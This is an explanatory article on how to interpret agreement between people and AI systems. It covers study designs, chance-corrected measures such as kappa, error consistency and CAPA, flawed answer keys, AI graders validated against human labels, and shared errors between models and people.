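# Interpreting agreement between people and AI systems of different competence

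## What can lie behind a person's agreement with an AI system?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the decision. Such systems advise on bail, X-ray images and whether an online review is genuine. To learn how much the advice matters, researchers often measure the *agreement rate*, or agreement fraction, which is the share of cases where the person's final answer is the same as the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found this measure in eight.

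Suppose a reviewer goes through 100 answers from an AI system, accepts 79 and overrules 21. The agreement rate is 79%. If the AI got exactly 21 answers wrong, the reviewer may have checked every answer carefully and caught every error. But a reviewer could get the same rate without reading any of the answers, by accepting those the software marks as confident and rejecting the 21 it flags as doubtful. Or the reviewer may have solved all 100 cases before seeing the AI's answers, and then found that 79 matched. That much agreement by coincidence is plausible. On questions with two options, a person and an AI system that each get about 88 of 100 right, with unrelated errors, will match on about 79, with both right on roughly 77 and both wrong on one or two.

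Two reviewers may both agree with an AI system, one having already solved the cases and the other having read none of them. If the AI were switched off, the first would hand in the same work, while the other would still have to start.

### Four routes to the same answer

These reviewers differ in their *unaided answers*, the answers they gave, or would have given, without seeing the AI's. A person's final answer can match the AI's in four ways. The person and the AI may have independently reached the right answer or independently made the same mistake. The person may also have reached a different answer and dropped it for the AI's, or taken the AI's answer without forming any view of the case.

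In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) played descriptions of simulated trauma patients to 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians, who had to decide under time pressure whether each patient needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed neurosurgery. For half of the decisions, a recommendation appeared on the screen after the spoken description ended. The researchers deliberately made one in four recommendations wrong. Clinicians could answer at any point and change their answers later, so the timing of their clicks shows which answers came before the advice. Excluding cases where the clinician moved on before the recommendation appeared or ran out of time, 166 of 271 final answers (61%) matched the recommendation.

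| How the clinician came to match the recommendation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer before the recommendation appeared | 88 | 26 |
| Switched to it afterwards | 15 | 2 |
| Gave a first answer only afterwards | 29 | 6 |
| Total | 132 | 34 |

Of the 166 matches, 114 (about 69%) were in place before there was any recommendation to follow. Only 17 were visible changes of mind. The matches with wrong recommendations are more instructive, because 26 of those 34 were mistakes the clinicians had already made. Two things make these counts harder to interpret. The display, in the role of an AI, summarised patient information throughout, so even the early answers were not wholly free of its influence. The 35 answers that clinicians gave only after the recommendation could also belong to any of the four routes. Some clinicians may have been about to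 choose that answer anyway, and others may have been waiting for a hint.

People often match an AI's answer without being influenced by it, and not only in trauma care. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. They found that people and the AI initially disagreed in about 33% of cases and already had the same answer in the rest. *Baseline agreement* is the rate at which people's unaided answers match the AI's on the same tasks. *Shared intuition* is the underlying tendency to reach the same answer independently, right or wrong. Berger and colleagues also found that when one person had correctly disagreed with a mistaken AI, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer made the AI's mistake 53% of the time.

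Adoption without forming a view is harder to catch, because it leaves no earlier answer behind. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models it as a choice the person makes before touching the task: accept the AI's recommendation, or solve the case. With a reward $\gamma$ for a correct decision, a penalty $\beta$ for a wrong one and an effort cost $\lambda$ for solving, a rational person accepts when

$$P_{AI} > P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

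where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person would be right. Put the reward and the penalty at one euro each and the effort at 20 cents, and the last term comes to 0.1. Somebody who would get the case right 85% of the time then has reason to wave through an AI that is right only 80% of the time.

Some definitions of reliance exclude agreement by a person who has not formed a prediction of their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that the person has their own prediction for every case and also consults the AI, and treats reliance as hardly conceivable otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for an experiment that can collect those predictions, but it seems much less reasonable for a reviewer with a queue of cases to clear.

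### Competence, trust, reliance and the rest

*Competence* means how accurately a person or an AI system performs a given set of tasks without seeing the other's answers. Which of them is more competent can therefore depend on the tasks. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people were right about 51% of the time when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, while the AI was right 87% of the time. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%.

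*Trust* is the attitude of expecting the AI to perform well. *Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting the AI's answer when the person's unaided answer was different or they had not formed one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly distinguishes a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party from acting on that party's advice.

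*Overreliance* means following the AI more than is warranted, but researchers do not agree on what is warranted. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, count every task on which a participant agreed with a wrong AI prediction, which they describe as common practice. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person first had the right answer and then gave it up. In the trauma experiment, 34 decisions meet the looser definition but, judging by the clicks, only two meet the stricter one. Schemmer and colleagues give an ethical reason for the distinction, which is that talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis is different from sharing the doctor's error. Both definitions judge reliance by its outcome. If it is judged by expected benefit instead, a person who follows a usually reliable system and happens to encounter one of its errors has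 not necessarily overrelied.

*Discrimination* is the ability to tell the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. Berger and colleagues distinguish it from a person's general readiness to take advice. A pathologist might disagree with the AI on 20 slides, of which the AI has ten right. She could switch to the AI's answer on eight of the slides it has right and two of those it has wrong, or on five of each. She switches ten times either way, but she is discriminating only in the first case. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this is possible only if the AI's errors follow some pattern, since nobody can pick out errors that fall at random.

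A person and an AI have *complementarity* when they are more accurate together than either is alone. For example, if the person scores 70% alone and the AI 80%, they have complementarity if they score 85% together, but not if they score 78%, even though that is eight points better than the person alone.

### Two experimental designs

Most experiments use one of two designs, which Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call paradigms in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*. In a *sequential design*, the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. In a *concurrent design*, the task and the AI's answer appear together and the person answers once.

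In the concurrent design, people see the AI's answer along with the task, so researchers don't observe what they would have answered unaided. Tejeda and colleagues point out that when a person's answer matches the AI's, the person may have switched to it or may have already reached it alone, and the data would look the same. In a typical study, by Zhang and colleagues, 47 participants worked out people's occupations from 50 short biographies, each with the AI's prediction printed above it, and the researchers computed agreement and overreliance from the single answer that followed. A partial remedy is to have other people do the same tasks without help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), on a system for checking court rulings against defendants who never responded, counts overreliance where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers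 got the same item right. This comparison gives a fair idea of how reviewers tend to answer unaided, but it can't show what a particular reviewer would have answered on a particular item.

The sequential design records the unaided answer, so it shows every switch, but it cannot show influence when the first answer already matches the AI's. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They state that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer matches the AI's, and Schemmer and colleagues drop these cases from their measure for the same reason. Von Felten and colleagues also noticed that participants who have seen the AI's advice on earlier cases may carry the AI's tendencies into their next first answer, so by the thirtieth case that answer may not be truly unaided.

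Asking people to answer before they see an AI's advice may also change how they treat it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the concurrent group, which saw the AI's answers from the start, and 89% in the sequential group, which answered first. The sequential group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, so nearly all of its agreement existed beforehand. Overall agreement is also a weak measure here, because the AI marked only 11% of findings as present, and a radiologist who left every box on its preset "no" would have matched it on 89% too. The findings the AI marked as present are a better test. Radiologists also reported 71% of these in the concurrent group and 65% in the sequential group. With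 11 people in one group and eight in the other, the estimate is rough, but it suggests that people who have committed themselves to an answer are less willing to go along with the AI.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one; some used both. Tejeda and colleagues note that many real applications are concurrent, showing the advice from the start, because that is simpler and saves time. Most of the evidence on reliance therefore comes from a design that many users of AI advice never encounter.

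### A worked example with 100 tasks

An example with invented numbers shows all the routes to agreement at once. Suppose there are 100 tasks with two options each, so that two wrong answers are always the same. Working alone, the person is right on 60 tasks and the AI on 90. Their errors are independent, so the AI is right 90% of the time whether the person is right or wrong. Both are then right on 54 tasks (90% of 60), only the AI is right on 36 (90% of 40), only the person is right on six, and both are wrong on four.

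The person then sees the AI's answers. When the two answers to a task already match, the person keeps their answer, as Tejeda and colleagues and Berger and colleagues also assume in their models. When the answers differ, the person switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 36 tasks that only the AI got right, and on 3 of the 6 that only the person got right.

| Unaided result | Tasks | Match before advice | Person adopts AI's answer | Final match | Final answer correct |
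|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 54 | – | 54 | 54 |
| Only the AI right | 36 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 21 | 79 | 75 |

Baseline agreement is 58%, final agreement is 79% and final accuracy is 75%. A sequential experiment would record every column. In a concurrent experiment, the researcher would see only the final answers, and could calculate final agreement and accuracy from them, but not baseline agreement or the 21-point increase in agreement.

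## How much agreement do the two accuracies alone predict?

In the 100-task example, the person and the AI gave the same answer on 58 tasks before the person saw any advice. Their accuracies, 60% and 90%, predict that number if neither party's errors depend on the other's. The same calculation works for any pair and gives a baseline to compare with an observed agreement rate. Reversing it gives an estimate of the AI's accuracy from the agreement rate, but that estimate is often very poor.

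### Expected agreement

Call the person's accuracy $p$ and the AI's $q$. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share $pq$ of the tasks, and their answers match there. Both are wrong on a share $(1-p)(1-q)$. With two options, these tasks are matches too. With $L$ options there are $L-1$ ways to be wrong, and if each party spreads its errors evenly over them, two wrong answers coincide with probability $1/(L-1)$. Expected agreement is therefore

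$$A = pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{L-1}$$

| Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Expected, two options | Expected, four options | Expected, ten options | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.6% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 37.8% | 100% |
| 60% | 90% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 70% |
| 60% | 99% | 59.8% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 61% |
| 80% | 90% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 90% |
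| 90% | 90% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 100% |

Two accurate parties agree often even without any contact. But if one party is much less accurate, agreement stays near that party's accuracy however accurate the other becomes. Replacing the 90% accurate AI with a 99% accurate one raises expected agreement with the 60% accurate person by less than two percentage points.

The baseline can also differ greatly between similar-looking tasks. Berger and colleagues measured accuracies that predict 51% agreement on hotel reviews and 76% on book reviews. Someone who saw only these agreement rates might conclude that people relied on the AI more for books.

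The formula is more likely to underestimate baseline agreement than to overestimate it, because both of its assumptions usually fail in ways that raise agreement. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and errors cluster on hard tasks. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of each party's errors and the other two attract 15% each, two wrong answers coincide about 54% of the time instead of 33%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 language models on a multiple-choice test and found that every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the $1/(L-1)$ rule predicts.

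### The ceiling on unaided agreement

The last column of the table holds whether or not errors are independent. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 tasks and the person on 60, the AI must be right on at least 30 tasks that the person gets wrong. Their answers differ on those 30, so their unaided agreement can't exceed 70%, however similar their mistakes. In general, the ceiling is $1-|p-q|$. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives this limit and a floor of $|p+q-1|$ for two-option tasks. The floor is 50% here, because the AI's ten errors can fall on at most ten of the 60 tasks the person gets right, which leaves at least 50 that both get right.

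The ceiling is useful for concurrent experiments, in which people see the AI's answers from the start and their unaided answers aren't recorded. Suppose their final answers match the AI's on 95% of these tasks. Then at least 25 of every 100 final answers must differ from what people would have answered alone. A researcher can conclude this with only a sound estimate of people's unaided accuracy on the same tasks, which a separate group can provide.

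The ceiling gives only a minimum number of changed answers, often well below the true number. In the 100-task example, final agreement was 79%, so the ceiling shows that at least nine answers changed, but 21 actually did. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the ceiling is 100% and can't show that any answers changed.

### Correcting for chance

Because accurate parties match so often anyway, researchers commonly report agreement after a correction for chance:

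$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

The result is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is complete. The definition of chance depends on the measure.

Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure of agreement, calculates expected agreement from how often each party gives each answer. If both say "yes" half the time, expected agreement is 50%. If both say "yes" 95% of the time, it is about 90%, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

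Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show that kappa can change greatly with the mix of answers even when agreement stays the same. Two examiners judged whether 60 dogs were suitable for breeding, based on their left eyes. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), both saying "yes" to 52 and "no" to one. Expected agreement was 86%, so kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", agreement was still 88% but kappa rose to 0.77. The low kappa does reflect a real weakness, since both examiners said "no" to only one of the eight dogs that at least one of them rejected. But a kappa from one set of cases is a poor guide to another set with a different mix of answers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes the same effect to cases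 where one outcome is very common or where one evaluator strongly favours one answer.

Kappa also ignores which answers are correct. Two parties who are usually right will agree more often than kappa's chance baseline because both tend to find the truth. Geirhos and colleagues developed *error consistency* to correct for this when comparing human observers with image-recognition systems. They mark each answer as right or wrong, then compare how often both parties are right or both are wrong with $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, the rate expected if parties with accuracies $p$ and $q$ made errors independently. A score of 0 means that the parties share no more errors than their accuracies predict.

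In the 100-task example, observed agreement before advice and the agreement expected from the two accuracies are both 58%, so error consistency is 0. Kappa can differ because it also depends on the correct answer to each task, which the example did not specify. Suppose that "yes" is correct for half the tasks in each row of the example. The person and the AI then each say "yes" 50 times, the agreement expected from those rates is 50%, and kappa is (0.58 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.16. If "yes" is correct for all 100 tasks, the person says it 60 times and the AI 90 times. Expected agreement rises to 58% and kappa falls to 0, although both are as accurate as before and agree on the same tasks.

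| Measure | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 58% | 79% |
| Kappa, "yes" correct for half the tasks | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Kappa, "yes" correct for all tasks | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Error consistency | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The difference between kappa and error consistency grows with competence. On balanced two-option tasks, two parties with accuracies $p$ and $q$ and independent errors have a kappa of $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If both are 90% accurate, their kappa is 0.64 and their error consistency is 0.

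Error consistency can mislead too, because a value that seems to show weak similarity may be the highest that the two accuracies allow. If a person is 60% accurate and an AI is 90% accurate, the highest possible value is (0.70 − 0.58)/0.42, or 0.29. They reach it only if the AI gets right every task that the person gets right.

Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which is a problem when questions have more than two options. Two models that gave different wrong answers to every question would score a perfect 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), whose expected agreement includes the $1/(L-1)$ term. CAPA also uses the probability that a language model gives to each option, instead of only its top choice. For each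 question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate expected agreement, CAPA replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability that the model gives to the correct option.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, whose correct answers are A and then B. One model gives A a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the other gives it 70% and 60%. Both models choose A twice, though with quite different confidence, so both get the first question right and the second wrong, and error consistency is 1. Goel and colleagues list kappa as 0, but strictly it is undefined, because expected agreement is 100%. For CAPA, observed agreement is 0.61 and expected agreement is about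 0.51, which gives 0.21.

People rarely attach probabilities to their answers, so Goel and colleagues give the chosen option a probability of 1. With two options, CAPA then equals error consistency. With more, it is the ordinary agreement rate corrected by the formula for $A$. CAPA suits comparisons between a person and an AI on multiple-choice questions better than kappa does, because the option letters mean different things in different questions.

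### Inferring the AI's accuracy from agreement

Often nobody knows how accurate an AI system is, and its agreement with people is the only evidence available. For two options and independent errors, the formula rearranges to

$$q = \frac{A - (1-p)}{2p - 1}$$

Each extra point of AI accuracy changes agreement by only $2p-1$ points, so the estimate multiplies any error in measured agreement by $1/(2p-1)$.

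| Accuracy of the human judge | Agreement with an AI that guesses | Agreement with a perfect AI | Error in estimated AI accuracy if agreement is off by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 3.75 points |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 6 points |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 15 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No estimate possible |

If a judge is right 60% of the time, their expected agreement with an AI system rises only from 50% to 60% as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Agreement of 58% therefore implies an AI accuracy of 90%, but that estimate is imprecise. On 100 tasks, sampling error alone gives the agreement rate a standard error of about five points, which becomes 25 points in the estimate of the AI's accuracy. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to three points would take nearly 7,000 tasks. The estimate also depends on knowing the judge's accuracy. If the judge is really right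 62% of the time, the same agreement rate implies an AI accuracy of 83%.

More answer options help, because two wrong answers then coincide less often. With four options and a judge who is 60% accurate, a three-point error in agreement becomes an error of about six points in estimated accuracy. The judge becomes useless only at 25% accuracy, the level of guessing.

Shared errors distort the estimate more. Suppose the person and the AI in the 100-task example are both wrong on the same six tasks instead of four, with their accuracies unchanged. Both are then right on 56 tasks and they agree on 62, so the formula gives an accuracy of 110% for the AI.

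Agreement can rank systems in the wrong order. A perfect AI matches the person who is right on 60 of the 100 tasks on only those 60. An AI that is right on those 60 and ten more, but repeats the person's mistakes on the other 30, matches on 90. Goel and colleagues found a similar distortion when AI judges marked other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

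### When the AI is more accurate than the answer key

An answer key can be treated as a human judge, since it has an accuracy too. When problems have numerical answers that nobody could guess, independent wrong answers almost never match, so expected agreement is the product of the two accuracies, $pq$. A perfect AI would score only as high as the key's accuracy. A system that scores higher must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

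For most of the history of AI testing, this mattered little, because the experts who wrote the answer keys made far fewer errors than the systems they tested. That is no longer a safe assumption. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49. It appeared at first to have failed several more, but going back to the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original human solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with the AI's. If there had been four such errors, for example, the uncorrected score would have been 45 out of 50, and four of the five apparent failures would have been errors in the key.

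Checking disagreements this way can't reveal mistakes that the key and the AI share. Such mistakes should be very rare for answers of this kind if the key and the AI's answers were produced independently. But they weren't fully independent, because some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own solutions.

The one problem that none of the five AI systems solved asked for a differential equation that would generate a given curve. Chandra and colleagues say that its solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so even this last disagreement is not a clear case of an expert being right and an AI wrong.

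Flawed keys have distorted better-known tests much more. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol on six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal. After the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions in a condensed matter set and removed one, the model's average score on the set rose from 61% to 87%.

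On four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. The 19 model errors therefore show how many of its apparent failures were real, and don't give an error rate for all its answers. But they do show that a disagreement between the model and the answer key is now weak evidence about which of them is wrong.

Agreement among several systems can help locate faulty answer keys. Bradley looked for questions on which at least 36 of the 37 language models had chosen the same "wrong" answer, and found seven among more than 12,000. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Checking seven questions by hand takes little time, but such questions are rare, and when fewer models agree, a shared mistake is a more likely explanation.

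### Validating AI graders against people

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to grade work that would take people too long to mark, such as essays, code and medical advice. They usually validate a grader by measuring its agreement with human labels on a sample, and often accept it if it agrees with those labels about as much as people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, one AI grader had a kappa of 0.77 with the combined labels of five experts, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

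Combining several people's labels makes this comparison uneven. Suppose that three people and an AI are each right 80% of the time on two-option questions, with independent errors. Any two people agree on 68% of the questions. A majority vote of the three is right about 90% of the time, because it cancels out some individual errors, and the AI agrees with it on 74%. The AI seems to match people better than people match each other, although it is only as accurate as each of them. The study of scientific laws also reports a fairer comparison, between the AI graders and each expert separately. The kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, which suggests that combining the labels did not create the result there.

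*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in software engineering. Six people rated how well each of 400 notes on code changes explained the reason for the change. On the half of the notes where ratings differed most, agreement among the people was 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle graded scores. GPT-4's agreement with their median rating was 0.63. Comparing each person with the median of the other five raised the human figure to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

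Selecting contested items also gives an outside grader a misleading advantage over people. Items count as contested because these particular people disagreed about them, so selecting them lowers measured human agreement without affecting the outside grader. He and colleagues showed this by putting a human rater in the AI's place on a set of code summaries and using the other raters' disagreement to select the contested ones. The human "outperformed" the other raters by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on summaries of Python code. GPT-4-turbo, tested in the same way, had smaller leads of 0.26 and 0.30.

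He and colleagues also tested newer graders. Over all 400 notes, one person's agreement with the others was 0.78, GPT-4's was 0.75, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64. These newer models are much more capable than GPT-4, so their lower scores probably don't mean that they understand explanations less well. They may apply different standards from the raters, or respond less well to a prompt that earlier researchers had selected for its results with GPT-4. We can't tell which from their agreement with the raters. Part of the shortfall also comes from the measure. On the 85 notes that all six people rated identically, Opus 4.8 scored −0.03, which He and colleagues attribute to a lopsided distribution of scores, the same effect that lowered kappa for the dogs' eyes.

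When people agree poorly with each other, an AI system can match their level of agreement without being very accurate. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) uses an AI grader to judge whether language models give up a position when challenged. On 30 items, the kappa between two human annotators was 0.395, and the grader's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469. The paper attributes the low agreement to many cases being ambiguous, which is plausible. If the labels are balanced and the annotators are equally accurate with independent errors, each is right about 81% of the time, and a perfect grader would reach a kappa of only 0.63 with either of them. With so few items, the standard error of each kappa is around 0.17, so a mediocre grader and an excellent one could easily have produced the same result.

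Results from medicine look stronger. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between AI graders and experts of 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78. On balanced two-option labels, two parties with independent errors would reach a kappa of 0.78 if each were right about 94% of the time. If they shared errors, they could reach the same kappa with lower accuracy. The study with the lowest kappa had 80% raw agreement, and one rating was much more common than the others.

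The choice of labels affects how well a test separates good graders from poor ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 AI graders on several sets of human labels. On MT-Bench, where experts had said which of two chatbot answers they preferred, the graders matched between 79% and 85% of the labels. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the range was 65% to 96%. Noisy labels would narrow the range of scores in this way, as a 60% judge does, but so would easier comparisons, and the two tests differ in both label noise and difficulty. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on chance-corrected agreement with the preferences but 20th on correctness. Someone who chose it for its agreement with people would get a grader that picked the correct answer about two times in three, when guessing would be right half the time.

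## How often do people and AI systems make the same mistake independently?

The formula for expected agreement assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. In practice, some of them coincide, in two ways. *Shared difficulty* means that both tend to fail on the same tasks, as when a radiologist and a software program both misread a blurred X-ray. A *shared lure* is a particular wrong answer that both are prone to give. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to say Sydney than Perth, and so is a language model trained on human writing.

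When a person and an AI system both get a two-option question wrong, they must have given the same answer, so their agreement can't show whether something misled them. With $L$ options, wrong answers picked at random would match at a rate of $1/(L-1)$, or 33% for four options. If the wrong answers match more often than that, something probably drew both to the same one.

Two parties can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without sharing a misconception, because some people and models favour certain positions in a list. Suppose each party independently puts half of its wrong answers in the same one of three positions and a quarter in each of the others. When both are wrong, their answers will match 37.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if they chose evenly among the positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) therefore uses a baseline that preserves how often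 each language model picks each option. OpenAI's models and the two smaller of three Claude models still chose the same wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts.

### Full overlap in the 100-task example

In the 100-task example, the person is right on 60 tasks and the AI on 90. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on four tasks. If the person instead misses all ten tasks that the AI misses, their accuracies stay the same, but both are right on 60 tasks, only the AI is right on 30, and both are wrong on ten.

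| | Independent errors | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 36 | 30 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Agreement, two options | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement, four options, random wrong answers | 55.3% | 63.3% |
| Agreement, four options, always the same wrong answer | 58% | 70% |

With two options, full overlap in errors raises baseline agreement from 58% to 70%. If final agreement were 79%, a researcher who assumed independent errors would attribute 21 points of agreement to the advice, when it added only nine. In the four-option rows, shared difficulty alone raises agreement from 55.3% to 63.3%, and a perfect lure, where all shared errors fall on the same wrong option, adds another 6.7 points to reach 70%.

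Overlap has an even larger effect on apparent overreliance. Before seeing any advice, the person makes four of the AI's ten mistakes if errors are independent and all ten if they overlap fully. The looser definition counts every match with a wrong AI answer as overreliance, so a person whose errors overlap fully would seem to follow the AI blindly.

### Second opinions from people who have not seen the AI's answer

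While testing an alternative to AI advice, Berger and colleagues measured how often people make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answer. In their *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on 41,809 existing judgements by 1,229 people, covering 3,220 cases. Of the ten datasets, two concern skin cancer, two colonoscopy and three online reviews, while the others cover deepfake videos, news headlines and whether offenders would be rearrested. Each judgement was a choice between two options. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case unaided, worked out what the tree would have decided, and compared the results with those of people who received the AI's advice.

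| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Second person, without seeing the AI's answer, sides with the AI | 71% | 53% |
| First person, shown the AI's answer, switches to it | 34% | 20% |

Second persons thus rejected a wrong answer from the AI in only 47% of cases, although the AI had influenced none of them.

People who saw wrong advice rejected it far more often, in 80% of cases. They had already found the right answer and mostly kept it, whereas the second person had to solve the case from the beginning, so the higher rate doesn't mean that seeing the AI's answer protects people from its mistakes. People shown advice also kept most of their wrong answers, adopting correct advice in only 34% of cases. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree gained more accuracy than it lost. It was more accurate than advice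 in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

The second opinions suggest that people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong. The second person was right on 71% of the cases where only the AI had been right, and on 47% of those where only the first person had been right. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the second person should have done at least as well on the second group of cases as on the first.

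Two features of the data probably exaggerate this overlap. First, these percentages come from a statistical model fitted to individual cases, about 62% of which are rearrest predictions. The people and the AI both had limited information about each offender, often too little to predict rearrest. Second, Berger and colleagues followed the original studies in counting "uncertain" colonoscopy diagnoses as wrong, and they also counted ChatGPT as wrong when it was unsure about a headline. So in some of the "same mistakes", one party gave a wrong answer while the other only said it was unsure.

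The overlap looks smaller when each dataset counts equally. The AI was then right in 77% of cases and unaided people in about 69%, which predicts roughly 60% agreement if their errors are independent, but they agreed in about 67%. The formula predicts 76% agreement for book reviews and 51% for hotel reviews, close to the actual 78% and 51%.

### Which wrong answers models share with students

Multiple-choice exams can reveal lures because they record which wrong option each student chose. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and about 60% were right on average. Liu and colleagues then gave the questions to language models from the Qwen and Llama families and checked whether each model's mistakes were the ones students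 made most.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Mistakes | Chose the most common student error | Second most common | Least common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (0.5) | 1,781 | 51.6% | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen (72) | 435 | 59.3% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama (1) | 1,887 | 49.2% | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| Llama (70) | 747 | 54.2% | 30.5% | 15.3% |
| Random errors | – | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The largest Qwen model made about a quarter as many mistakes as the smallest, but a larger share of its mistakes matched the most common student error. This result depends heavily on the method. The models saw all four options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how probable each answer's text was given only the question, the models' top wrong answer matched the most common student error only 38.7% to 43.7% of the time. Seeing the options side by side seems to produce much of the resemblance.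 Students also see the options together, so the higher figures from the multiple-choice format are more relevant for predicting agreement with students.

Even those figures overstate how often a model matches a particular student, because students who get a question wrong don't all make the most common mistake. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on which 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. If the largest Qwen model spread its errors over these options as in the table, its mistake would have about a 39% chance of matching that of a randomly chosen student who also got the question wrong, compared with 33% if it picked a wrong option at random.

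Models seem to share more wrong answers with each other than with people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models did so more often. The questions differ from those in the student data, so the comparison with 39% is rough.

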